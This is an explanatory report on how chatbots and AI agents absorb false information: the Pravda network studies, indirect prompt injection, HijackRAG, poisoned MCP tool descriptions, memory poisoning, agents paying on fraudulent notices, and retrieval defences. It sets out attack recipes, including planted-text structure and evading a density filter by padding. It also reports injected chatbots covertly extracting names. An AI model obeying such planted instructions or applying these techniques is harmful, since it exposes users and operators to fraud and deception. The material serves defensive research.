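There is little evidence on whether the change has worked. The Ukrainian news site 24tv reports in *AI-чатботи легко обманути* ("AI chatbots are easy to fool") that researchers got Google's system to accept other invented facts after the policy changed. It doesn't name the researchers or give the number of attempts. At most, this suggests the new wording hasn't stopped every such attack.

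### The dispute over the Pravda network

Germain said publicly what he had done. Responsibility is harder to establish when a chatbot repeats political propaganda, because the same claim may appear on hundreds of sites and nobody knows what the chatbot would have answered without them.

The main dispute concerns Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the newspaper of that name. It had 150 domains and published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to The Decoder. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. They work for NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. They believe Pravda publishes this material to influence AI models rather than human readers, a practice others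 call *LLM grooming*.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots on 22 April 2025 and found that only 5% of answers supported a false claim (*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). In their view, chatbots cite Pravda mostly because they can't find better sources on obscure subjects.

Two tests from 2026 give some indication of how large the problem is. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers false claims in the news generally, while NPR and NewsGuard together tested claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. The table compares all four.

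| | March 2025 (NewsGuard) | April 2025 (Misinformation Review) | January 2026 (NewsGuard) | July 2026 (NPR and NewsGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Subject | Claims spread by Pravda | Claims spread by Pravda | 10 false claims in the news | 15 false claims spread by three states |
| What the rate counts | Answers that repeat a false claim | Answers that confirm a false claim | Answers that repeat a false claim | Answers that don't fully debunk the claim |
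| Rate | 33% | 5% | More than 28% | About 25% |

The choice of questions explains part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues used 13 prompts: five from NewsGuard's report, three about well-known falsehoods and five that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters. In a later audit, described by Euronews (2025), NewsGuard wrote three prompts for each claim: a neutral one, one that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious one meant to get past the chatbot's safeguards. A rate averaged over all three doesn't measure how often chatbots repeat false claims to people who ask ordinary questions.

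But the questions can't explain the whole gap. The five NewsGuard prompts produced 160 of the 416 answers in the April study. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim had come from those prompts, the rate for them would have been only 13%. The two studies also tested different sets of chatbots, and the companies had nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard's report to fix the problem. Companies sometimes change how their products handle particular questions. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which its Bing search engine had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them.

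The scoring may also differ. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard counted some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard had separate groups for answers that debunked the claim (48.2%) and inconclusive answers (18.2%), so the disagreement must be about how it sorted individual answers. Outsiders can't check this without the full prompts and scoring rules.

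The 5% figure has problems too, because it comes from only 13 prompts, too few for a reliable estimate of how chatbots handle Pravda's millions of articles. The researchers got 416 answers by putting each prompt to each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Repeating a prompt tests a chatbot's consistency but adds no new claims, and three of the chatbots usually gave consistent answers.

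The rates also varied widely between chatbots. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers in both cities, accounting for 14 of the 21 cases. Only 8% of all answers cited a Pravda site, but nearly all of those 34 answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, which cited one in around three in ten of its answers.

Four of those 34 answers used Pravda to support a false claim. In the other 30, the chatbots usually warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, but about a third of the time they presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". The study did not count these answers as supporting disinformation. Counting them as failures would raise the overall rate from 5% to about 7%, and including any similarly vague answers that didn't cite Pravda would raise it further.

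### Deliberate seeding or missing information

Alyukov and colleagues tested whether grooming or data voids explained the Pravda citations by checking which prompts produced them. They argue that successful grooming would produce citations across all kinds of prompts, whereas data voids would produce them only on obscure subjects. Of the 34 citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the prompts that matched obscure Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The three prompts about well-known falsehoods produced none.

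This is good evidence that missing information matters, but it doesn't rule out deliberate seeding, because a campaign that floods the web would also have most of its effect where there are few competing pages. A data void explains why a false page reaches the chatbot, and seeding explains why someone published it.

The researchers accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does. Its sites mostly copy and translate material from other pro-Kremlin sources, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, whereas a campaign aimed at voids would presumably concentrate on obscure claims. That is a reasonable argument against deliberate targeting, but a network publishing 3.6 million articles a year could fill many voids without targeting them.

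The evidence that Pravda's operators want to influence chatbots is mostly indirect. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating, but not that it was Pravda's plan. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. The researchers who introduced the term "LLM grooming" were more cautious than NewsGuard. Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers only to a "potential intent".

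"Grooming" also covers two routes, since false pages can enter a model's training data or turn up when a chatbot searches the web. When a chatbot cites a Pravda page, it has probably found the page by searching, so the 34 citations are weak evidence on whether Pravda has changed any model's weights. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would be a better test. Training experiments with known amounts of poisoned data show that repeated falsehoods can change a model, but they don't show that Pravda's articles have done so.

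The network can also reach chatbots indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. A false claim that reaches Wikipedia this way may appear to come from a more reliable source.

Blocking Pravda's sites would help under either explanation, but if data voids are the main cause, other poor sources would often take their place. Alyukov and colleagues therefore recommend more support for journalism on neglected subjects. They also suggest that search engines warn users when a search hits a data void and pass the warning on to chatbots.

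### What the later tests add

NewsGuard's rates have moved up and down too much to show a clear trend. Its *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time in May 2025, counting non-answers as failures. For false news claims generally, the failure rate fell from 40% in June to 25% in July, again counting non-answers, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August, up from 18% a year earlier.

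The choice of claims could cause much of this movement. The August 2025 and January 2026 audits each used ten claims, so each claim accounted for a tenth of the answers. Replacing a claim that no chatbot repeats with one that they all repeat would raise the rate by ten percentage points, even if the chatbots hadn't changed. The January 2026 rate of more than 28% shows that the problem persisted, but a difference of a few points from an earlier audit is weak evidence that the chatbots changed.

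NPR's test is more informative about ordinary use because it had no malicious prompts and compared chatbots with search engines. For each of 15 false claims, NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and a leading one that assumed it had. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude all 30 questions in mid-July 2026. The claims first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so the chatbots probably had to rely on web searches for most of them.

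One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot corrected the premise. Overall, the chatbots debunked the false claims about three-quarters of the time.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only the worst failures. A chatbot failed if nothing in its answer challenged the false claim, while a search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page of results repeated the claim uncritically. The search engine test comes close to measuring a data void directly. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The comparison was demanding for chatbots because a search engine needed only one good link to pass, even if most users would have clicked on a different one.

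The AI summaries that search engines display above their results did worse than either. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the claims, while Bing's summaries usually failed to. The two aren't directly comparable, because Google produced a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half, and the questions Bing answered may have been easier or harder than the rest.

Some answers contained the truth but were still misleading. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a fake Le Point video that pro-Russian sites had spread. Meta AI said only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation. NPR counted answers like this as failures in its main results, though they would pass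 under a scoring system that required only a warning somewhere in the text.

The test also gives some support to the data-void explanation. State-aligned sources appeared more often when Claude failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. These sources may have misled Claude, or a lack of good pages on the subject may explain both their presence and the failures. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools were wrong more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

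Google objected that NPR's questions are rare and don't represent normal use. Alyukov and colleagues similarly argue that users are unlikely to see such falsehoods unless they ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject. This is reassuring about chance exposure to propaganda, but less so about targeted attacks, because an attacker can choose an obscure subject and then give people a reason to ask about it. For example, a fraudster could advertise a fake investment fund and wait for cautious customers to ask a chatbot whether it is genuine.

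Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) found that six commercial chatbots were much less reliable on news when the prompt was imperfect, and that their accuracy varied considerably between regions. NPR asked all its questions in English, but it cites a study in Nature in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese, apparently because the government has so much control over Chinese-language media. Chatbots may therefore be less likely to reject a state's false claims when asked in the language of that state's media than when asked in English.

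## False notices and injected instructions in tool-using systems

Someone who gets a false answer about an investment fund still has to decide whether to send the fund money. If the system that reads the false information can also make payments, it may send the money before anyone checks.

### One payment, two attacks

Suppose a small company connects an agent to its email and to a payment function. A fraudster who wants the company to pay £2,400 into the wrong account can try either a false notice or an injected instruction.

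| Step | False notice | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The email | Claims that a regular supplier has changed banks, and gives a new account number | Looks like a routine delivery update, but has hidden text ordering any AI assistant to pay £2,400 into the fraudster's account |
| The user's request | Pay the supplier's £2,400 invoice, using the details in the email | Summarise today's emails |
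| What the model has to judge | Whether the notice is true | Whether text in an email has any authority to order a payment |
| The tool call | Pay £2,400 to the fraudster's account | Pay £2,400 to the fraudster's account |
| The loss | £2,400, and the company still owes the supplier | £2,400 |

The payment software runs the call in both cases because the call has the right format. In the second case, the user didn't ask for a payment, so a program that compared the tool call with the user's request could block it without knowing whether anything in the email was true. That program would let the first payment through, because the user did ask for it and only the account number is wrong. To catch that error, someone has to check the number against a source the fraudster doesn't control, such as the supplier's earlier invoices.

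An attacker could use an injected instruction to change only the account number in a payment that the user requested. The tool call would match the request in every other respect.

### How text in a document becomes an instruction

An injected instruction works because a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. The developer's rules, the user's request and the text of an email all go into the same context, with markers to show where each begins. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but the model has no separate input for instructions when it calculates the next token.

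Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection and demonstrated a range of attacks. They built a chat application on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with simulated functions for searching the web, reading and sending email, and keeping notes. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 search chatbot. It could read the page open in the user's browser, so they put instructions in the invisible comments of a page on their own computer.

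In one test, Bing Chat received instructions to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but not how to do it. A researcher posing as a journalist asked about the weather. The chatbot turned the conversation to the user's work, asked whether they wrote under their real name, and later offered a link that would have sent the name to the attacker. In the email application, an injected message made the model forward the same instructions to people in the user's address book, much as a computer worm spreads. Bing Chat also accepted instructions from a web page that it would have blocked if the user had typed them.

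Several of the attacks changed what Bing Chat told its users. One made it summarise search results wrongly. Greshake and colleagues class this attack as untargeted because they didn't choose the wrong summary in advance. Another gave its answers a political slant. All these attacks were demonstrations on early systems, with no reported success rates, so they show what was possible in 2023 but not how often the attacks would have worked.

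### HijackRAG

An instruction planted in a document collection still has to meet the retrieval condition. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *HIJACKRAG*, do this with a planted text in three parts:

planted text = retrieval text + hijack text + instruction

In the black-box version, the retrieval text is a copy of the target question, as in PoisonedRAG. The hijack text is meant to draw the model away from the question. The researchers adapted it from prompts submitted to a public competition in manipulating language models, which drew more than 600,000 entries. The instruction then specifies the output the attacker wants.

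They tested this on 100 questions from each of the three datasets that Zou and colleagues used, again with five planted texts per question and five retrieved texts. The black-box attack succeeded 90–97% of the time on three open models (Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and ChatGLM3-6B). With Llama-3-8B, leaving out the hijack text cut the success rate to 22–23%, although the system still retrieved nearly all the planted texts. Leaving out the question cut the success rate to zero, because the system retrieved none of the planted texts. The full attack succeeded less often, 73–85% of the time, with Contriever, the retriever used in the PoisonedRAG experiments.

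As with PoisonedRAG, the planted texts filled almost the whole context. But HijackRAG's success rate fell less when the system retrieved more texts. With ten texts in the context, half of them genuine, it still succeeded 69–88% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues report that the rate stayed fairly stable up to 50. PoisonedRAG's rate on HotpotQA fell by more than half with 50 texts. The two studies used different language models, so the comparison is rough, but the difference makes sense. A genuine document can contradict a false claim about where the Olympics took place, whereas an order to print something makes no claim for a document to contradict.

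However, these tests used the same target output for every question, a phrase announcing that the attacker had taken over. A user would notice it at once, and a model can print it without accepting anything false. HijackRAG might succeed less often if the instruction named a wrong answer that conflicted with the model's memory. The closest evidence comes from Zou and colleagues, who compared PoisonedRAG with a plain instruction that named a false answer. That instruction still succeeded on most of the Natural Questions and HotpotQA targets.

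### Tool descriptions

An agent also reads the descriptions of its tools, and outsiders write many of them. In late 2024 Anthropic introduced the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Each tool comes from a *server*, a program that supplies the tool's name and a description in ordinary language. When an agent connects to the server, its software copies the descriptions into the model's context before the user has asked for anything. The model then relies on them to choose a tool.

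A tool's description can contain a false claim without containing any instruction. *ETDI* (2025) points out that nothing in the standard protocol checks whether a tool described as "official" or "secure" really is. In its example, an attacker copies the name, description and supposed maker of a trusted document scanner. An agent that picks the copy gives the attacker whatever access the real scanner would have had.

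In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested tool descriptions that do contain instructions. They took the tools of 45 real MCP servers, added a poisoned tool, and gave the model an ordinary request. The poisoned tool's description set a rule for other tools, such as requiring every email to go to a different recipient, supposedly for secure routing. An attack succeeded if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action. The poisoned tool never had to run, so a check on what it does would not detect the attack.

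Across 20 model settings, the attack succeeded in an average of 36.5% of valid replies. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and every model refused less than 3% of the time. More capable models were often easier to attack, which the researchers attribute to these models following instructions better. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Injections from older benchmarks almost never worked when Wang and colleagues moved them into tool descriptions. Those injections contained only a harmful action, while the descriptions that worked also specified when to take the action and included a plausible reason for it. The reason is a false claim about how the system works, such as that a security rule requires a company's email to pass through a stranger. These attacks therefore rely partly on misinformation, even though their central part is an order.

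MCPTox tested single requests, but the protocol's design suggests that the effect would last. The agent reloads the description whenever it connects, so a tool the user approved once can affect every later session. The tool's operator can also get a harmless description approved and then replace it, a tactic known as a *rug pull*. According to *MCPXKIT* (2025), such changes can stay hidden because nobody monitors the descriptions in real time. *MCP-38* (2026) describes instructions in tool descriptions that the model reads but the user's screen doesn't show, so reviewers may miss them even in the original text.

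### Stored memory

Greshake and colleagues gave the model in their chat application a place to store notes, and an injected instruction made the model save part of the attack there. After a reset, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from its notes, when it followed the injected instruction again.

Many assistants now keep facts about their users from one conversation to the next, and a false fact saved this way would be less conspicuous than a saved instruction. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested documents that make an assistant save a false fact about the user, such as that the user prefers a certain brand or always wants files uploaded to a certain address. The attacker can't see or edit the memory and takes no part in the later conversation.

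For the attack to work, the assistant must save the false memory, retrieve it in a later session, and act on it. An attack on an ordinary document collection doesn't need the first stage, because the planted text is already in storage. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the same three stages, notes that memory software may summarise or rewrite what it saves, so only the meaning of the attacker's text has to survive.

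Pulipaka and colleagues embedded the attack in realistic documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code. The table shows how often each model saved the false memory when it controlled its own memory, and how often it then acted on a false memory that the system had retrieved for a related task.

| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a memory meant to change its actions | Acted on such a memory in a related task, once retrieved |
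|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The researchers achieved these rates with wording developed through an automated search, in which one model proposed versions and another criticised the failures. A simpler attack, a fake user review, made the two GPT models save the memory less than 5% of the time, but worked on 37–79% of attempts with Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek.

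The last column also assumes the memory has already been saved and retrieved. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined all three stages, the attack changed the agent's actions in 3–66% of related tasks, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 presumably had the lowest rate, since it rarely saved these memories. On unrelated tasks, the combined rate was at most 5%.

They also tried the attack in the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, where it planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each. These attacks had already succeeded in the main experiment, so the test shows that the results carry over to real products, but not how often a new attack would work.

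Designers can't easily avoid the problem by having agents save and retrieve less. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving more helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities, and that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning. One reason may be that the injected instruction is gone by the time the memory does harm. Only a short false statement about the user remains, and the model has to decide whether to act on it.

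### Acting on notices the model distrusts

*Beyond Belief* tests that decision directly, using false statements without injected instructions. Its researchers used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to generate 196 false notices from fictional organisations, and GPT-4o to write a matching genuine notice from the same organisation for each. Of the false notices, 79 were requests for credentials or payments, and 117 were about logistics such as schedules, locations and procedures.

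In each test, the model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it, in the same conversation, to do what the notice called for. The model had simulated tools for forms, payments, messages and calendar events. The researchers counted an action as harmful if the model made a complete tool call containing the harmful details, such as a payment to the false account. They also ran the test without the rating step. The table shows the share of false notices on which each model took the harmful action.

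| Model | No rating | Rating first | Rating first, notices rated 3 or lower | Rating first, logistics | Rating first, credentials and payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 93% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 95% | 65% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 98% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 48% | 0% |

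The models acted on 27–99% of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy. Omitting the rating raised harmful actions by an average of 15 percentage points, and by 27 points for credentials and payments. Asking for a rating therefore changes the behaviour it is supposed to predict, so a test that always asks for one will make an agent look safer than it is. The result also suggests that operators could take the simple precaution of having the agent rate each message before acting.

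Gemini never acted on a credential or payment notice in the rating-first test, so it would probably have refused to pay the false supplier. But it acted on nearly half of the logistics notices, even though it rated them only 1.7 on average. It seems to respond more to the kind of action than to whether the notice is credible. Acting on a logistics notice is also harder to call a mistake, because a model cannot check whether a fictional office has moved, and a human assistant might do what the user asked too.

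The results were similar for 204 real attacks from archives, which the researchers adapted to the same tools. Half were false claims that fact-checkers had collected, and half were *smishing* messages (fraudulent texts sent to phones). The four open models acted on 65–99% of the attacks they rated 3 or lower. Gemini acted on 45% of the fact-checked claims but only 5% of the smishing messages. The fact-checked group is a weaker test of false notices, because human reviewers found a concrete instruction to the reader in only 30 of 50 sampled claims.

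Two more experiments help explain why a low rating didn't stop the models. In one, the user forwarded the message and listed the details a tool call would need, but left the assistant to handle it as it thought best instead of asking for the action. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, but legitimate ones fell about as much. In the other, the researchers added spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of a scam to 395 notices without changing what they claimed or asked for. The average rating fell by almost a point, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Even notices rated 1 or 2 led to harmful actions 64.6% of the time. The user's request evidently influenced the models' actions much more than how suspicious the notice looked.

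### What warnings cost

The researchers then tried several messages that might make the models more careful. The simplest was a 44-word *forewarning* that fraud often involves urgent deadlines, account checks or fees, with an instruction to verify such claims through an independent official channel before acting. Two longer messages, called *prebunks*, added AI-written examples of misleading text and explained what was wrong with them. Psychologists have used this method to make people more resistant to misinformation. A fourth message reminded the model of the rating it had just given.

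| Model | Harmful, no message | Harmful, forewarning | Harmful, two prebunks | Harmful, reminder | Legitimate, no message → forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 62–63% | 63% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 81–82% | 56% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 56–57% | 51% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 11–16% | 11% | 89% → 48% |

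The forewarning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen, and neither prebunk did better on any model. All three messages improved how well the models' ratings separated false notices from genuine ones, including Qwen's, but Qwen still acted on nearly all the false notices. An operator who looked only at the ratings would think the messages had worked on Qwen too.

For Gemini, the forewarning cut harmful actions on false notices from 29% to 7%, but it also cut legitimate actions on genuine notices from 89% to 48%. Whether the forewarning helps overall depends on how common false notices are. If half of all notices were false, it would block about two legitimate actions for each harmful one it prevented. If one in 100 were false, which is probably closer to the rate in most people's inboxes, it would block about 185 legitimate actions for each harmful one.

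Gemini already refused every credential and payment notice without the forewarning, so the benefit was also limited to the less serious category, logistics, where harmful actions fell from 48% to 12%.

The test's design may explain part of the loss of legitimate actions. The forewarning told the model to verify claims through an official channel, but none of the four tools could look anything up, so a model that tried to follow the advice could only decline. An agent with access to a company directory or past invoices might be able to follow the advice and still complete the task.

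### Training a model to decline

The researchers also tried training Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to resist false notices. They trained each model to answer 249 false notices with a fixed refusal and to carry out the user's request when the notice was genuine, using 249 genuine examples. A control version of each model got the same amount of training, but only on genuine notices. The researchers trained each version three times, then tested it on the 204 archived attacks and 203 genuine requests.

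| Model and test | Harmful: untrained | Harmful: control | Harmful: trained to decline | Legitimate: control → trained to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 99.5% → 96.6% |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.5% → 99.3% |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.3% → 83.9% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.5% → 99.0% |

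With the rating question, this reduced harmful actions far more than any of the messages had. Llama took only slightly fewer legitimate actions, but Gemma failed to complete about one genuine request in six. The control versions of both models, which were trained only to use tools correctly, were more likely to act on an attack than the models had been before any training, which is a risk for developers.

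The protection was much weaker without the rating question, even though the training had never included that question. For Llama, the three runs also differed so much that the average of 70.9% is unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from the control ranges from 62 points fewer harmful actions to 8 points more, so the training may have had no effect in that condition. A developer who trained the model once could get a version that resists most attacks or hardly any.

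It is also unclear what the models learned to recognise. In the one training pair the paper prints in full, the false notice says that a university has closed and that students will lose their financial aid unless they reapply by 5 pm. The genuine notice invites students to register for a volunteer fair. A model could tell these apart by tone alone. If the other pairs are similar, the trained models may decline genuine notices that are urgent, and a test with only mild genuine notices wouldn't reveal this.

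Adding one of the prebunks to the trained models cut harmful actions further, to 12.9% for Llama and 7.4% for Gemma. But the models then completed only 76.0% and 71.6% of the genuine requests, and the researchers advise against combining prebunks with training.

### From simulated actions to deployed agents

A simulated payment is good evidence of what the model would write, since the model produces the same kind of tool call whether or not the money is real, but it is weaker evidence that someone would lose money. The simulation left out safeguards that might prevent a loss, such as an agent asking the user to confirm the payment or a bank noticing that the account name doesn't match the supplier's. The scoring also counted an action as harmful even if the model warned the user about it, though a user who saw the warning in time might stop the payment. MCPTox has a similar limit because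 it recorded only the tool calls that models wrote, not what happened afterwards.

Other features of the tests could make deployed agents look safer than they are. The tests ask the model to rate every message first, which few agents do. The main results also come from a single reply to each notice, but an attacker can send many versions and needs only one to work.

The user's request is the hardest part of the test to interpret, because when a user explicitly asks for a payment, the test measures obedience as well as susceptibility to misinformation. This setup matches an office where the bookkeeper has already believed the false notice and only the agent can still stop the payment. It matches an agent that handles an inbox alone less well, since the attacker then has to persuade the model without the user's help.

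The forwarded messages come closer to that second case. Gemini acted on only 1% of them, while the four open models acted on 34–65%. Still, the user had picked out the account numbers and links, which an unsupervised agent would have to find itself. When the researchers added a sentence telling the models they could decline, harmful actions fell by 33 percentage points, but legitimate ones fell too.

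Because the organisations are fictional, the agent also lacks evidence it might have in a real company, such as years of correspondence with a supplier. That correspondence could include the old account number, which would let the agent notice the change. But suppliers do sometimes change banks, and a genuine notice could be identical to the fraudster's except for the account number. A more realistic test would include pairs of genuine and fraudulent notices and give the agent a way to check them.

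## Defences that check or outvote the retrieved evidence

A fraudulent notice may differ from a genuine one only in its account number, so reading the text more carefully isn't always enough. The operator of a retrieval system can also try to stop a false document when someone adds it to the collection, when the retriever returns it, when the model answers from it, or when a user reports the wrong answer. Each defence relies on a difference between planted and genuine documents, such as who supplied them or how many other documents agree with them. An attacker who can remove that difference can usually get past the defence.

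### Controlling what enters the collection

The most direct defence is to keep false documents out, but few researchers have worked on it. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, most of the attack papers start with the stored collection, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers act mainly there. Two of those four trace planted documents after an attack, and the other two protect the collection in advance. D-RAG controls access and keeps decentralised records of where documents came from. Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptographic records to link an answer to its evidence.

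*Provenance* is the record of where a document came from. It can prove that a text came from a certain publisher, but not that the text is true. If an attacker edits a Wikipedia page before an operator copies it, the record will correctly list Wikipedia as the source of the false text. Provenance therefore helps only as far as each source controls its own contributors, and it doesn't stop an employee with permission to approve documents from approving false ones.

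Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), tested a provenance filter that withholds any chunk from a document not on a list of approved documents, called a *manifest*. The test system answered 150 questions about UK building standards, such as the required width of an escape stair, from 850 chunks of official guidance. With five planted passages per question and no defence, it gave the attacker's value on 33 questions (22%). In the main configuration, the filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy when there was no attack, though a variant that handled the knowledge graph differently lost 32 points.

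The filter had a gap because the software, LightRAG, also builds a knowledge graph from the documents, and the descriptions it writes of the graph's entries and relations carried no record of their source. When a genuine amendment was left off the manifest, its wording still reached the model on 14 of the 16 questions where this could be measured. The planted passages reached the model the same way. An operator therefore has to check a document before the software indexes it, because a false claim can remain in summaries and graph entries after the filter has blocked the original text.

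A manifest suits building regulations because one government issues them. It is much less useful for a system that searches the live web, where the operator can't approve each page in advance. The same thesis also illustrates the problem with an incomplete list. The filter ignores content, so it excludes any unregistered document, true or false.

### Filters for suspicious texts

Filters check the retrieved texts before the model reads them. The simplest filters measure perplexity, on the assumption that planted texts read less naturally than genuine ones. This is true of the strings of disconnected words that some white-box attacks produce, but a language model can write false claims in ordinary prose. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustRAG* that the perplexities of planted and clean texts overlapped considerably, although an earlier study had reported a marked difference. A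 threshold strict enough to catch most planted texts would also remove many genuine ones.

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looked for a different sign. A planted text has to resemble the question and support an answer, so it tends to be crowded with words related to both. Their FilterRAG first has a small language model answer the question from one retrieved text alone. It then computes

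density = occurrences of words related to the question or that answer / number of different words in the text

and discards the text if the density reaches a threshold. The filter doesn't need to know which answer is false, because it uses whatever answer the text itself produces.

In an invented example, a planted text has 28 different words and related words occur 21 times, so its density is 0.75. A genuine passage has 80 different words and 16 such occurrences, a density of 0.20, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two. But if the attacker adds 42 new words on other subjects, the planted text's density falls to 21/70, or 0.30, and it passes. However, the padding may weaken the text's match with the question. Genuine texts can also fail the test, since a one-line directory entry that names a company's chief executive consists almost entirely of related words.

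Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is hard to set. Their second filter, ML-FilterRAG, combines density with perplexity and other features in a small classifier trained on labelled examples of clean and planted texts. This avoids choosing one threshold by hand, but the classifier learns to recognise known attacks. They built both filters to stop PoisonedRAG, whose texts are unusually easy to recognise by density because they open with a copy of the question.

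Other filters compare the retrieved texts with one another. TrustRAG's first stage assumes that if an attacker has a language model write several texts for one false answer, the texts will be similar. It divides the embeddings of the retrieved texts into two groups with *k-means*, a method that repeatedly assigns each vector to the group with the nearest average. It then removes a group whose members are suspiciously close together. A check on shared wording keeps it from discarding a group that contains only one planted text among genuine ones.

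The first stage does little against a single planted text, because there is no other planted text for it to resemble. With GPT-4o and one PoisonedRAG text, this stage, used alone, lowered the attack success rate from 39% to 35% on Natural Questions and from 48% to 46% on HotpotQA.

Retrieval scores have the opposite weakness. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that measure how far apart the retrieved texts' scores are. A planted text often scores well above the genuine ones, so a large gap or a wide spread is suspicious. They set the thresholds so that about 1% of clean questions would trigger a false alarm, and had the system decline to answer whenever a detector fired. The table shows how many answers containing the target each detector would have stopped, with Llama-3-8B (2024) answering and five retrieved texts per question.

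| Dataset | Planted passages per question | Stopped by score gap | Stopped by score spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 59 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 32 of 64 | 36 of 64 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 1 of 92 | 1 of 92 |

With five planted passages on HotpotQA, the context contained no genuine text, and none of the five stood out because all had high scores. The gap detector still failed when Dahal and Xiong gave genuine and planted texts the same length limit and when they used a different similarity measure. With another answering model, Mistral-7B, the detector likewise stopped 78 of 80 target answers with one planted passage but none of 100 with five.

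An operator could combine a score detector, to cover single texts, with clustering, to cover groups. But an attacker who knows about both could plant two or three differently worded texts with moderate scores. Xu and colleagues point out that many filters assume planted texts are abnormal, while newer attacks aim for fluent texts that fit the collection. They recommend relying more on a document's source, its behaviour across many questions and its influence on the answer, because these are harder to disguise.

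### Retrieving more texts or rewording the question

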